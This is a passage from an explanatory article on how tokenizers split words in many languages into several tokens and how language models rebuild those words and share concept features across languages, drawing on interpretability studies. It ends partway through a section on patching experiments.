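# How Splitting Words into Many Tokens Affects Concept Formation Across Languages in Language Models

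## What are tokens, layers and concept features?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Before the model processes the text, a separate procedure called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. The tokenizer uses a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, which developers set before they train the model. Common English words are usually single tokens, but words in many other languages are split into several, so the same content can take several times as many tokens as in English. Researchers call this over-segmentation.

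Multilingual models nevertheless seem to process many meanings in the same way across languages. Researchers have found concept features inside them, which are directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that respond to a meaning, such as smallness, rather than to a particular string. Feature sharing means that a model uses the same concept features for the same meaning in different languages. When a word is split into five pieces, none of them has the meaning of the word, so the model has to combine them before it can represent that meaning. This process is called detokenization, and the model has a fixed number of layers in which to do it.

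### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current vocabularies come from one of two algorithms. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the first, byte pair encoding (BPE), from data compression. BPE starts with every word in the training sample split into single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It counts all neighbouring pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats, never merging across a word boundary. The developer chooses only the number of merges. Given a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first four merges produce "r" with the end mark, then "lo", "low", and "er" with the end mark. The word "lower", which is not in the dictionary, is then split into two tokens, "low" and "er" with the end mark.

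Unigram works in the opposite direction. Kudo's *Subword Regularization* (2018) describes an algorithm that starts with far too many candidate tokens and gives each one a probability. The probability of a split is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In each round, the algorithm fits the token probabilities to the sample, calculates how much worse the fit would be without each candidate, and drops the least useful ones. It repeats this until the vocabulary is the right size, always keeping all single characters. For new text, the tokenizer normally picks the split with the highest probability.

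Unigram and BPE differ more in where they cut words than in how many tokens they produce. Land and Pinter (2025), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, built tokenizers of both kinds for English, German, Korean, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. With 32,768 entries per vocabulary, Unigram needed 54.0 million tokens on average for the training text and BPE needed 53.8 million. In English, however, Unigram cut at 61 percent of the boundaries between meaningful parts of words, while BPE cut at 19 percent. So two tokenizers with similar token counts can give a model quite different pieces to build words from.

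Neither algorithm alone can encode a character that never occurred in the training sample, and Sennrich and colleagues note that such characters stay unknown. Byte fallback solves this by reserving 256 tokens in the vocabulary, one for each possible value of a byte. The tokenizer then represents a missing character as the bytes that encode it in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. A basic Latin letter takes one byte, but a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. Text in a script with few vocabulary entries of its own can therefore have more tokens than letters.

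### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the sentence "She became a Libertarian" can illustrate how they handle a split word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses "Libertarian" as an example of a word that reaches the model in two parts, "Liber" and "tarian". If the tokenizer keeps the other three words whole, the model receives five tokens.

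The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) stored as that token's row in a learned table. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "tarian" has the same one after "Liber" as after "vege". GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that Kamoda and colleagues analyse, adds a second vector for the token's position in the text.

The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position and leaves its length unchanged, and the running sum is what researchers call the residual stream. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, write the step as follows, with *h* for the vector, *i* for the position and *j* for the layer:

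*h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + *f*ⱼ(*h*₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

The list inside the brackets stops at position *i*, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In the example, nothing about "tarian" reaches the vector at "Liber". The model can therefore hold the whole word in one place only at the position of the last piece or at a later position.

The function *f* has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, and the score between two positions is the product of one position's query with the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and each position takes in the values of the earlier positions in proportion to those weights. If the query at "tarian" matches the key at "Liber", information about "Liber" moves to the position of "tarian". The second part, the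 multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP can respond to a combination, such as "tarian" right after "Liber", and add information about a political outlook that neither piece has alone.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is the same for every input. The largest model in Llama-2, the Meta family that Wendler and colleagues study, has 80 layers whether a word is one token or six.

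### How researchers look inside

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer, which gives the next-token probabilities that the vector would produce if it came from the last layer. It needs no extra training. It cannot detect any part of the vector that is orthogonal to the output token embeddings, and this is a large part of the vector in the middle layers of Llama-2.

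Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. If it does, this is causal evidence that the output depends on something in the vector, which the logit lens cannot provide. If the output doesn't change, the evidence against such a dependence is weak, because the relevant information may be at another position or spread over several layers, as Qian and Scherrer (2026) note about their own single-position patches in *Language Defaults Before Content*.

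A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate a vector as the sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers inspect the texts on which each direction is most active, and if those texts share a meaning, they treat the direction as a concept feature. Qian and Scherrer measured how closely the approximation matches the original vector, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.90 to 0.96, but a set for Llama 3.1 scored only 0.26 to 0.55, so researchers may fail to find a feature because the dictionary is inaccurate.

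Transcoders use the same kind of sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so they describe what the MLP does as well as what the vector contains. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers can then trace which features affect which others and draw the result as a graph.

Translation retrieval measures representation alignment, or how close a model's vectors are for a sentence and its translation. For each sentence in one language, researchers find the nearest vector among many sentences in another, then count how often it belongs to the correct translation. The translation only has to be closer than the other sentences in its language, so retrieval can be perfect even if all French sentences are some distance from all English ones, as long as the sentences are arranged the same way within each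 language.

### The three-phase picture

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 short lists of translated words and applied the logit lens at every layer. One list, for example, paired French words with their Chinese translations and stopped just before the Chinese for "fleur" (flower). In the first 40 layers of the 80-layer model, probability was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. The English word led from layer 41 to layer 70, although the task was to translate into Chinese. The Chinese word led only in the last ten layers.

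In their interpretation, the model works in three phases. Early layers build a better representation of the current token, partly by joining it to earlier tokens of the same word. Middle layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages, since English made up about 90 percent of the training text. Late layers turn the concept into a word of the target language. The first phase has the least evidence, because the logit lens found nothing readable in the early layers. The measurements also don't show how many of the 40 layers it takes to rebuild a word, because they all come from the last position in the prompt, which holds an opening quotation mark.

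Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by a different method in a 2025 study published on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced the features behind each answer. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then suppressed the "antonym" features and inserted "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The intervention worked only at about four times the features' natural strength, so it is good evidence that the features have this role but weaker evidence that they alone are responsible for it. In the graph for the French prompt, the pieces of "contraire" (opposite) together activate abstract multilingual features, which is a small case of detokenization.

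The broader test in the Transformer Circuits Thread study used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which don't share a writing system. In its summary, Anthropic states as a general rule that shared circuitry increases with model scale, but the study compared only two models, on three languages with plenty of training text.

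Later work also suggests that languages share representations in the middle layers. In 2025 experiments summarised in *LangFIR* (2026), Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to change language and concept separately in intermediate layers. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall of multilingual features in 12-layer models they trained, even when the training data contained no English, but not in a 4-layer model. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that in Qwen-3-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, representations of different languages are very similar from layer 6 to layer 55 and then separate.

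Qian and Scherrer tested the order in which output language and content emerge across layers. They took pairs of prompts with the same content, one that the model translated well and one that it translated badly, and copied the vector at the last position from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, vectors from runs with English output switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16, whether or not they came from the same sentence. The source sentence began to matter at layer 17. On a four-option reading test, copying a vector from the same question gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17, while a vector from a different question left accuracy at about chance. Most target languages other than English settled only at layers 22 to 24. Two other models showed the same order, with content becoming available between 44 and 59 percent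 of the way through the layers.

Middle layers still seem to carry information about which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to identify a sentence's language from the vectors in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Across about 200 languages, it scored between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer, where 1 would be perfect. They accept that the same layers may also contain shared concepts. Both can be true because a vector can carry a concept in some directions and the language in others, so a classifier can detect the language no matter how much information about the concept is present.

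There is less agreement about the early layers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares how colours are arranged relative to one another in different languages, and finds that the arrangements match best at the embeddings (0.61 to 0.71 on average) and less well by the final layers (0.29 to 0.56). *CLaS-Bench* (2026) places most language-specific information in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and describes the early layers as language-agnostic. Part of the conflict probably comes from measuring different things. Two languages can arrange their colours in the same pattern and still use entirely different features to do it, so the colour result does not contradict the low feature overlap that Anthropic found in early layers. The *CLaS-Bench* result is harder to reconcile with that finding. The current evidence is fairly strong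 that the middle layers are shared across languages and the final layers are language-specific, but weaker that the early layers are language-specific.

None of this shows what happens to a language that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces. When Wendler and colleagues asked Llama-2 to repeat a word, the English version was more probable at first in most languages, but in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose alongside it. They suggest tokenization as a possible reason, since every Chinese word in their test was a single token, against 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. *LinguaMap* reports that in the middle layers of Qwen-3-32B, English and Spanish reach a similarity near 0.99, while English and Hindi stay just under 0.9. The extra work of rebuilding split words in the early layers could produce this gap, but so could less Hindi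 in the training data, a different script, or differences between the languages themselves. These results leave open whether heavily split languages reach the shared phase later or less completely, and whether the tokenizer is the cause.

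## Why are some languages split into more tokens than others?

Researchers measure over-segmentation with three ratios, called fertility, the token premium and the byte premium, and a language can score badly on one and well on another.

### Fertility

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = tokens in a text ÷ words in the text

In 2021, Rust and colleagues linked fertility, the average number of tokens per word, to the quality of multilingual models, as *The African Language Tax* (2026) recounts. Measuring fertility requires a definition of a word, which many writing systems don't supply. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Thai has them only between phrases. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) therefore counts space-separated words for scripts such as Latin and Devanagari, but single characters for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer averages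 1.3 tokens per word in English, while Google's Gemma 3 averages 0.37 tokens per character in Thai. The Thai figure means that an average token covers almost three characters, so it is not comparable with the English one. For this reason, Gubler compares tokenizers only within one language. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) also counts Chinese by the character and other languages by the word, so its Chinese values need the same caution.

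Long words can make fertility, the average number of tokens per word, a misleading way to compare languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer split that word into six tokens, its fertility would be 6. At one token per word, the English sentence would also take six tokens, but its fertility would be 1.

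### Token premium

The token premium avoids the problem by comparing translations:

token premium = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English original

Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that one language can need up to about fifteen times as many tokens as another to express the same meaning. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues showed across 22 languages that needing more tokens makes commercial models more expensive to use, since providers charge per token, and fills a model's context window sooner. *The African Language Tax* credits these two papers with establishing the problem.

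There are two ways to average the ratio. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, adds up all the tokens in each language and divides one total by the other. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, calculate the ratio for each sentence and take the mean, so a short sentence counts as much as a long one. The choice seems to matter little. For Hindi in the GPT-4o tokenizer, Serval gets 1.61 and Churchill and Skiena get 1.59, on different texts.

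A more serious weakness is that the premium depends on how many tokens the tokenizer uses for English. The tokenizer for Anthropic's current Claude models has a French premium of 1.45, lower than the 1.58 of Meta's Llama 3. But Serval found that the Claude tokenizer splits all text into more pieces, using 84,000 tokens for an English corpus that other tokenizers encode in 52,000 to 54,000. It therefore also needs more tokens than Llama 3 for the French text, despite its lower premium.

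A premium can also be low because the tokenizer has lost the text. Churchill and Skiena report that T5, a Google model from 2019, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. The reason is more likely that T5 replaces most Chinese text with its symbol for unknown characters than that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, as they presume. Common Chinese characters take three bytes each, and their inventory of the vocabulary lists only 10 characters of that length.

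### Byte premium

The byte premium leaves the tokenizer out:

byte premium = bytes in the translation ÷ bytes in the English original

Arnett and colleagues cite byte premiums of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha (the national language of Bhutan) and 3.94 for Shan (a language of Myanmar). For a model that reads bytes directly, the byte premium is also the token premium. For any other model it can be misleading, because a tokenizer with whole words of a script in its vocabulary can cover many bytes with one token. The ratio also does not separate how many characters a language needs from how many bytes each character takes.

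*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) explains that UTF-8 uses two bytes for an Arabic letter and three for a common Chinese character or a Devanagari letter. The English word "heart" has five letters and takes 5 bytes. The Arabic word, قلب, has three letters and takes 6. The Hindi word, दिल, also has three characters (a consonant, a vowel sign and another consonant) but takes 9. The Chinese word, 心, takes only 3 because it is a single character, even though that character takes more bytes than an English or Arabic letter.

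These counts are only the upper limit on the number of tokens. A byte-level tokenizer can split दिल into one to nine tokens, depending on its vocabulary. The tutorial *Chapter 2 · Tokenization* lists token counts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 tokenizer for "The cat sat on the mat" and its translations. The table adds word and byte counts for the same sentences.

| | English | Arabic | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
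| Words | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 characters |
| Bytes | 22 | 37 | 55 | 18 |
| Tokens | 6 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Fertility | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 0.67 per character |
| Token premium | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Byte premium | 1.00 | 1.68 | 2.50 | 0.82 |

The Arabic sentence has more tokens per word than the English one and many more bytes, but fewer tokens in total. One short sentence of common words is far too little to rank languages, and the premiums are higher on longer texts.

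### How large the gaps are now

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Qwen3, the generation before Qwen3.5, on parallel text in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, although the texts had similar numbers of characters. Hindi needed over four times as many. Languages with less digital text tended to need more tokens, but script was the better predictor. Hindi has plenty of digital text, yet it needed far more tokens than many low-resource languages in Latin script. Official support didn't guarantee a low token count either, since Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 supports, needed more tokens than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't.

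Serval's measurements from September 2026 cover six openly available tokenizers, on 1,997 sentences of translated news. He works for Baracoda, which has built a competing French tokenizer, but these premiums involve only other developers' tokenizers. In the table, o200k is OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family, and Tekken is Mistral's. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses, but an experiment that Willison (2026) describes suggests it is also o200k.

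| Token premium | o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

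The premium for Wolof, a West African language in Latin script, stays between 1.62 and 1.79 across tokenizers, although there is little Wolof text online. Hindi ranges from 1.34 to 4.56 and Khmer from 2.43 to 14.32. In Gemma 3, Hindi has a lower premium than French. I think the finding about script therefore means that a non-Latin script makes a high premium possible, but whether a language has one depends largely on the tokenizer's developers.

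### Vocabulary allocation

Because BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, a training sample that is mostly English produces a vocabulary of mostly English words and parts of words. Serval tested this by training several BPE tokenizers, each with 50,000 entries, on the same total amount of French and English parliamentary text, varying only the share of French. The French premium was 1.81 to 1.83 with no French in the sample and fell to 1.17 with 25 percent French. Raising the share from 25 to 75 percent reduced the French token count by only another 2.3 percent and increased the English count by 3.8 percent.

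The experiment covers two related languages in one script, so the gain from a quarter share may not carry over to a vocabulary for a hundred languages. The same change does work on existing tokenizers, however. *R-BPE* (Hamdan, Al Mraikhat and Zaraket, 2025) took entries that served languages its users didn't need and reassigned them to Arabic. Arabic fertility fell by 24.4 percent on average across three models, and the vocabulary didn't grow.

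Gubler concludes that how a vocabulary is divided among languages matters more than its total size. Gemma 3 has 262,000 entries and gpt-oss has 200,000, yet they average almost the same number of bytes per token across languages (4.30 and 4.25). Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 164,000 entries, averages only 3.19, but it used 42,000 different tokens on a Chinese sample where GPT-2 used 6,500. Size still has some effect, since a larger vocabulary leaves room for more languages. In Churchill and Skiena's data, the Hindi premium fell from 4.83 with the GPT-4 tokenizer to 1.59 with the GPT-4o tokenizer, which has twice as many entries, but OpenAI may have changed the training sample too.

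### UTF-8

Because of how UTF-8 encodes text, words in some scripts need more merges to enter the vocabulary. Many current tokenizers, including Llama 3's, run BPE on bytes instead of characters. Starting from single bytes, "heart" needs four merges to become one token, and each merge adds an entry to the vocabulary. The Hindi word for "heart", दिल, needs six. Its three characters take three bytes each, and all begin with the same two bytes. One merge can join those two bytes, three more can complete the characters, and another two can join the characters into the word. The shared merge helps with every other word that uses these characters, but BPE still has to build the characters from bytes before it can join them into words.

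UTF-8 adds tokens for some languages, but this is avoidable. Hindi takes three bytes per letter in every tokenizer in Serval's table, so the encoding can't explain why its token premium is 4.56 in Qwen3 and 1.34 in Gemma 3. UTF-8 adds the most tokens when the vocabulary has few entries for a script.

### Word structure and spaces

Most tokenizers split text into smaller units, usually at spaces, before applying BPE. This step, called pre-tokenization, prevents BPE from merging tokens across word boundaries, so a text needs at least one token per word, however large the vocabulary is. "The cat sat on the mat" needs at least six tokens, while its Arabic translation could take four, because Arabic attaches "the" to the noun.

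Morphology, the way a language builds words from smaller parts, can instead increase splitting. If articles, case endings and pronouns attach to a word, the word has many forms, each form is rarer, and BPE is less likely to give it its own token. Basque, which adds case endings to nouns, has premiums of 1.54 to 1.89 in Serval's data, against 1.23 to 1.46 for Spanish. There is also much less Basque text than Spanish, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of morphology. Of the four causes, morphology has the weakest evidence here.

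Pre-tokenization can also cut inside a letter. Velayuthan and Sarveswaran (2025), cited by Arnett and colleagues, found that common pre-tokenizers treat vowel signs in Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala, such as the ि in Hindi दिल, like punctuation and separate them from their consonants. A larger vocabulary can't undo a split made at this stage. *MorphTok* (2025) reports that in 1,024 Hindi sentences, Llama 3.1's tokenizer produced 12,330 vowel signs as separate tokens, about twelve per sentence, while Gemma 2's produced 2,157.

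### Equal tokenizers for 97 languages

All the tokenizers in Serval's table serve many languages at once, so their premiums reflect both how vocabulary entries are divided among languages and properties of the languages themselves. Arnett and colleagues removed the competition for entries by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language. They covered 97 languages, with 300 megabytes of text per language and identical vocabulary sizes. The number of tokens needed for the same set of translated sentences still varied widely, with both BPE and Unigram, so unequal allocation is not the whole explanation.

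To find out what else contributes, the study first looked for correlations at a vocabulary size of 65,536. Overlap between training and test text explained 24 percent of the variation in token counts, the average length of the tokens used explained 17 percent, and the proportion of spaces explained 16 percent. Together the three explained only 30 percent, because they explain some of the same variation. The study then changed one factor at a time.

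*Training text.* For seven of the languages with the highest counts, the paper retrained the tokenizers on text translated to or from English, so that the content would match better. Token counts fell by about 1 percent. The paper concludes that data similarity has no meaningful effect, but the test was weak because the experiment barely changed that similarity. The new training text did not overlap significantly more with the test sentences than the old text had (p = 0.119).

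*Vocabulary size.* A larger vocabulary reduced token counts for every language but did not significantly narrow the differences between them. Giving each language its own vocabulary size narrowed them much more. The researchers estimated the size each language would need to reach a common target of 56,000 tokens, then trained new tokenizers at those sizes. The variance in token counts between languages fell to 0.15 times that of tokenizers with equal vocabularies.

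Tokenizers that could join several words into one token had lower token counts and smaller differences between languages at every vocabulary size. The proportion of spaces remained a significant predictor at all but one size, so joining words removes only part of the effect. Developers have since tried the method in multilingual tokenizers. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that, with an equally large vocabulary, its tokenizer uses 0.94 times as many tokens as GPT-4o's on English. An earlier version that couldn't join words used 1.07 times as many. But the earlier version used fewer tokens than GPT-4o's on 172 languages, and the new one does so on only 161. The new version has a smaller vocabulary than the earlier one, and its multi-word tokens take up entries that could have served other languages.

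Translation length and bytes per character still predicted token counts after the changes to vocabulary size and spaces. Arnett and colleagues trained no language models, so their results concern the causes of over-segmentation, not its effects on models.

### Parts, fragments and broken characters

Two words can have the same number of tokens but be split into very different kinds of pieces. For this reason, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a poor guide to how well a tokenizer fits a language.

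Some splits follow the structure of the word. Churchill and Skiena give the example of "unrelated", which splits into "un", "relat" and "ed". All three parts occur in other words with much the same meaning or function, so the model can learn something useful about each in advance.

Other splits produce arbitrary fragments. Mehta and colleagues show a tokenizer that cuts the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", which are unrelated to the name and also occur in unrelated words. A Hindi vowel sign cut off from its consonant is another such fragment, because it has no meaning alone even though it is a whole character.

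The most extreme splits break up characters. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how a tokenizer that runs BPE on bytes keeps the intermediate results of its merges, so its vocabulary can contain tokens that hold only part of a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes these tokenizers from those with byte fallback, where only the single-byte tokens can be incomplete. The two bytes that begin each character of दिल also begin many other Devanagari characters, so a token made of those bytes reveals the script but almost nothing about the word.

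A tokenizer can split words into many tokens without splitting them into meaningful parts. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) reports recall, the share of boundaries between meaningful parts at which a tokenizer cuts. Llama 2's recall is 1.00 in Georgian, Greek, Hebrew and Hindi, compared with 0.44 in German. This is probably because it cuts almost everywhere in those four scripts, and a tokenizer that cuts after every character can't miss a boundary.

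Bytes per token roughly indicate which kind of split is common in a language. In Gubler's Hindi sample, GPT-2 averages 1.7 bytes per token, less than the three bytes of a single character, so it must split many characters. Gemma 3 averages 9.3 bytes, about three characters, the length of दिल.

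## How does a model rebuild a word from its pieces?

In the most closely studied models, detokenization takes two steps. Attention moves information about the earlier pieces to the position of the last piece, and the MLPs combine it with the last piece into something close to the vector the model would compute for the whole word. Most of this happens in the first few layers. Nearly all the detailed evidence for this process comes from English.

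### The first evidence

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "de-tokenization" in 2022. According to Kamoda and colleagues, Elhage's team found neurons (single units of an MLP) that responded to "Libertarian", which their model's tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activity of MLP neurons and found some neurons that responded to particular sequences of tokens, which they called compound word neurons. The same year, Geva and colleagues reported that early layers build a joint representation of names such as "Beats Music". These findings show that some models combine the tokens of some words and names, but not that they do so for most.

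Feucht and colleagues (2024) studied which information disappears as a model processes text, an effect they called token erasure. According to *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), Feucht's team found that models "forget" the preceding tokens when they process a word or name of several tokens, but not when they process a single-token word. This suggests that the model replaces the separate pieces with something else, but it doesn't show what replaces them.

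### Reading a word from its last token

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether models rebuild words in general. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer of Llama-2 7B cuts into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the same tokens while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. For each of the model's 32 layers, they tried to tell words from nonwords by comparing the vector at the last token with its four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent at layer 13. It reached only 61 percent with the vector at the second-to-last token, so the difference between words and nonwords depends on the word being complete. Most of the real words the test missed were rare, such as "Unitarianism".

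To test whether the vector identifies the word, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to decode a vector into text. They took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of the embedding of X. If the model then generated all the tokens of the original word, the vector contained enough information to identify it. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced 64 percent of multi-token words. Most words became readable after 3 to 5 layers and some only after 15, but 22.6 percent were not readable at any layer. The researchers suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their term for the words it can recognise beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

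They also took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Using a version of the logit lens that compares vectors with input embeddings, they counted a word as recovered if the vector at "ts" was closer to the embedding of "cats" than to any other. The recovery rate peaked at over 80 percent at layer 15, then fell, possibly because the vector had begun to represent the next word. In total, 93.2 percent of the words were recovered in at least one layer, compared with 66 percent of words split by a typo.

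The artificially split words peak much later than the naturally split ones, but the two methods have different criteria for success. The logit lens succeeds only if the vector resembles one particular stored embedding, while Patchscopes runs the vector through the whole model again, so later layers can finish any incomplete processing.

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that rebuild words. They studied 5,571 two-token words, using single-token words for comparison. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a two-token word put more attention weight on the piece before it than a single-token word put on the word before it. In layers 3 to 17 it put less, which suggests that the model collects the pieces early and makes little use of them afterward.

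To test the MLPs, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They then found which MLP outputs at the suffix matched the whole word and set those outputs to zero. This removed the outputs of only about 5 percent of the layers, but the recovery rate dropped from 85 to 18 percent. Removing equally many random outputs had almost no effect. The method partly guarantees the drop, because the logit lens detects exactly what the researchers had removed.

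A test with capital cities avoids that problem. When the researchers split country names in two and asked for the capital, the model answered 88 percent correctly. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 74 percent, while removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 percent. The model therefore uses the rebuilt word in later computation.

Kaplan and colleagues also turned the readable vectors into embeddings for new tokens, so that the model could process a formerly split word as one token. On Arabic Wikipedia text, the model's overall accuracy in predicting the next token was 53.2 percent with the new tokens and 53.5 percent without them. The method adds only words that the model has already repeated successfully, so these results don't provide evidence about the Arabic words it fails to rebuild.

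### How attention finds the other pieces

The last token has to take information from the right earlier token and not from some unrelated word. In GPT-2, part of this selection is visible in the weights. Kamoda and colleagues analysed the first layer of the smallest version, which has 12 layers, without running the model on any text. Each layer contains several attention heads, which calculate attention in parallel with separate weights. Because GPT-2 adds a token embedding *e* and a position vector *p*, the attention score from position *i* to an earlier position *j* can be written as six terms:

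score = (*e*ᵢ*We*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ*Wp*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ*We*ⱼ + *e*ᵢ*Wp*ⱼ) ÷ (σᵢσⱼ) + (*be*ⱼ + *bp*ⱼ) ÷ σⱼ

*W* combines the head's query and key weights, *b* comes from a constant in the query, and σ is the spread of the vector's values, which the model uses to normalise the vector.

The term *e*ᵢ*We*ⱼ depends on which two tokens are involved. When "iens" is the current token, the two highest-scoring tokens in head 7, out of 50,257, are "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head links "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it also joins whole words into names. Head 7's scores predicted which pairs of tokens are common in web text, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 1, which mostly matches a token with itself, scored 0.40.

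The terms *p*ᵢ*Wp*ⱼ and *bp*ⱼ depend only on position and favour nearby tokens, so head 7 gives the most weight to a likely partner close by. A single-token word has no other pieces, so the model has to turn off this attention to the word's neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues don't identify where it does this. Their method also relies on GPT-2's separate position vectors, which Llama-2 doesn't have.

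### A measure of success

To judge whether a model has rebuilt a word, researchers need something to compare the result with. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, use the model's own vector for the unsplit word. They run Llama-2 7B once with "table" as a single token and once with "ta" and "ble", then compare the two vectors near the end of the model:

canonicity = cosine similarity of *h*(split word, last piece) and *h*(whole word), at Layer 30

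A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The study numbers the model's 32 layers from 0 to 31, so Layer 1 is the second. Most of the computation is complete by Layer 30, but the last layer changes the vector again to predict the next token.

Canonicity also correlates with the model's next-token predictions. Among the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the most probable next token was the same as for the whole word in 78 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

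The model often fails because it treats the last piece as the start of another word. After "ad" and "vanced", it predicts continuations such as "technology", just as it does after the whole word "advanced", but after "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". It fails in the same way when "shown" is split into "show" and "n". Both failed splits follow the structure of the word, so splitting a word into meaningful parts doesn't guarantee that the model can put them back together. These examples don't show how often this happens in ordinary text, since the tokenizer normally keeps both words whole and the model had little need to learn these splits.

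### Paired splits

The main experiments use pairs of split words that have one token in common. One member of each pair has high canonicity and the other low:

- *Same last token.* "po" + "or" gives a good match with "poor" (0.91), but "err" + "or" gives a poor match with "error" (0.48). The last position starts with the same embedding in both, so any difference must come from the earlier token, through attention.
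- *Same first token.* "fo" + "lder" succeeds (0.94) and "fo" + "od" fails (0.51). Attention has the same earlier token to read from, so most of the difference must come from how the model processes the last one.

Busigin and Pinter built 6,409 pairs of the first type and 6,254 of the second. They then copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and checked whether the failed run moved towards the *other* word. In the example, they put part of the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how similar the result was to "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

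gap closed = (patched − failed) ÷ (successful − failed)

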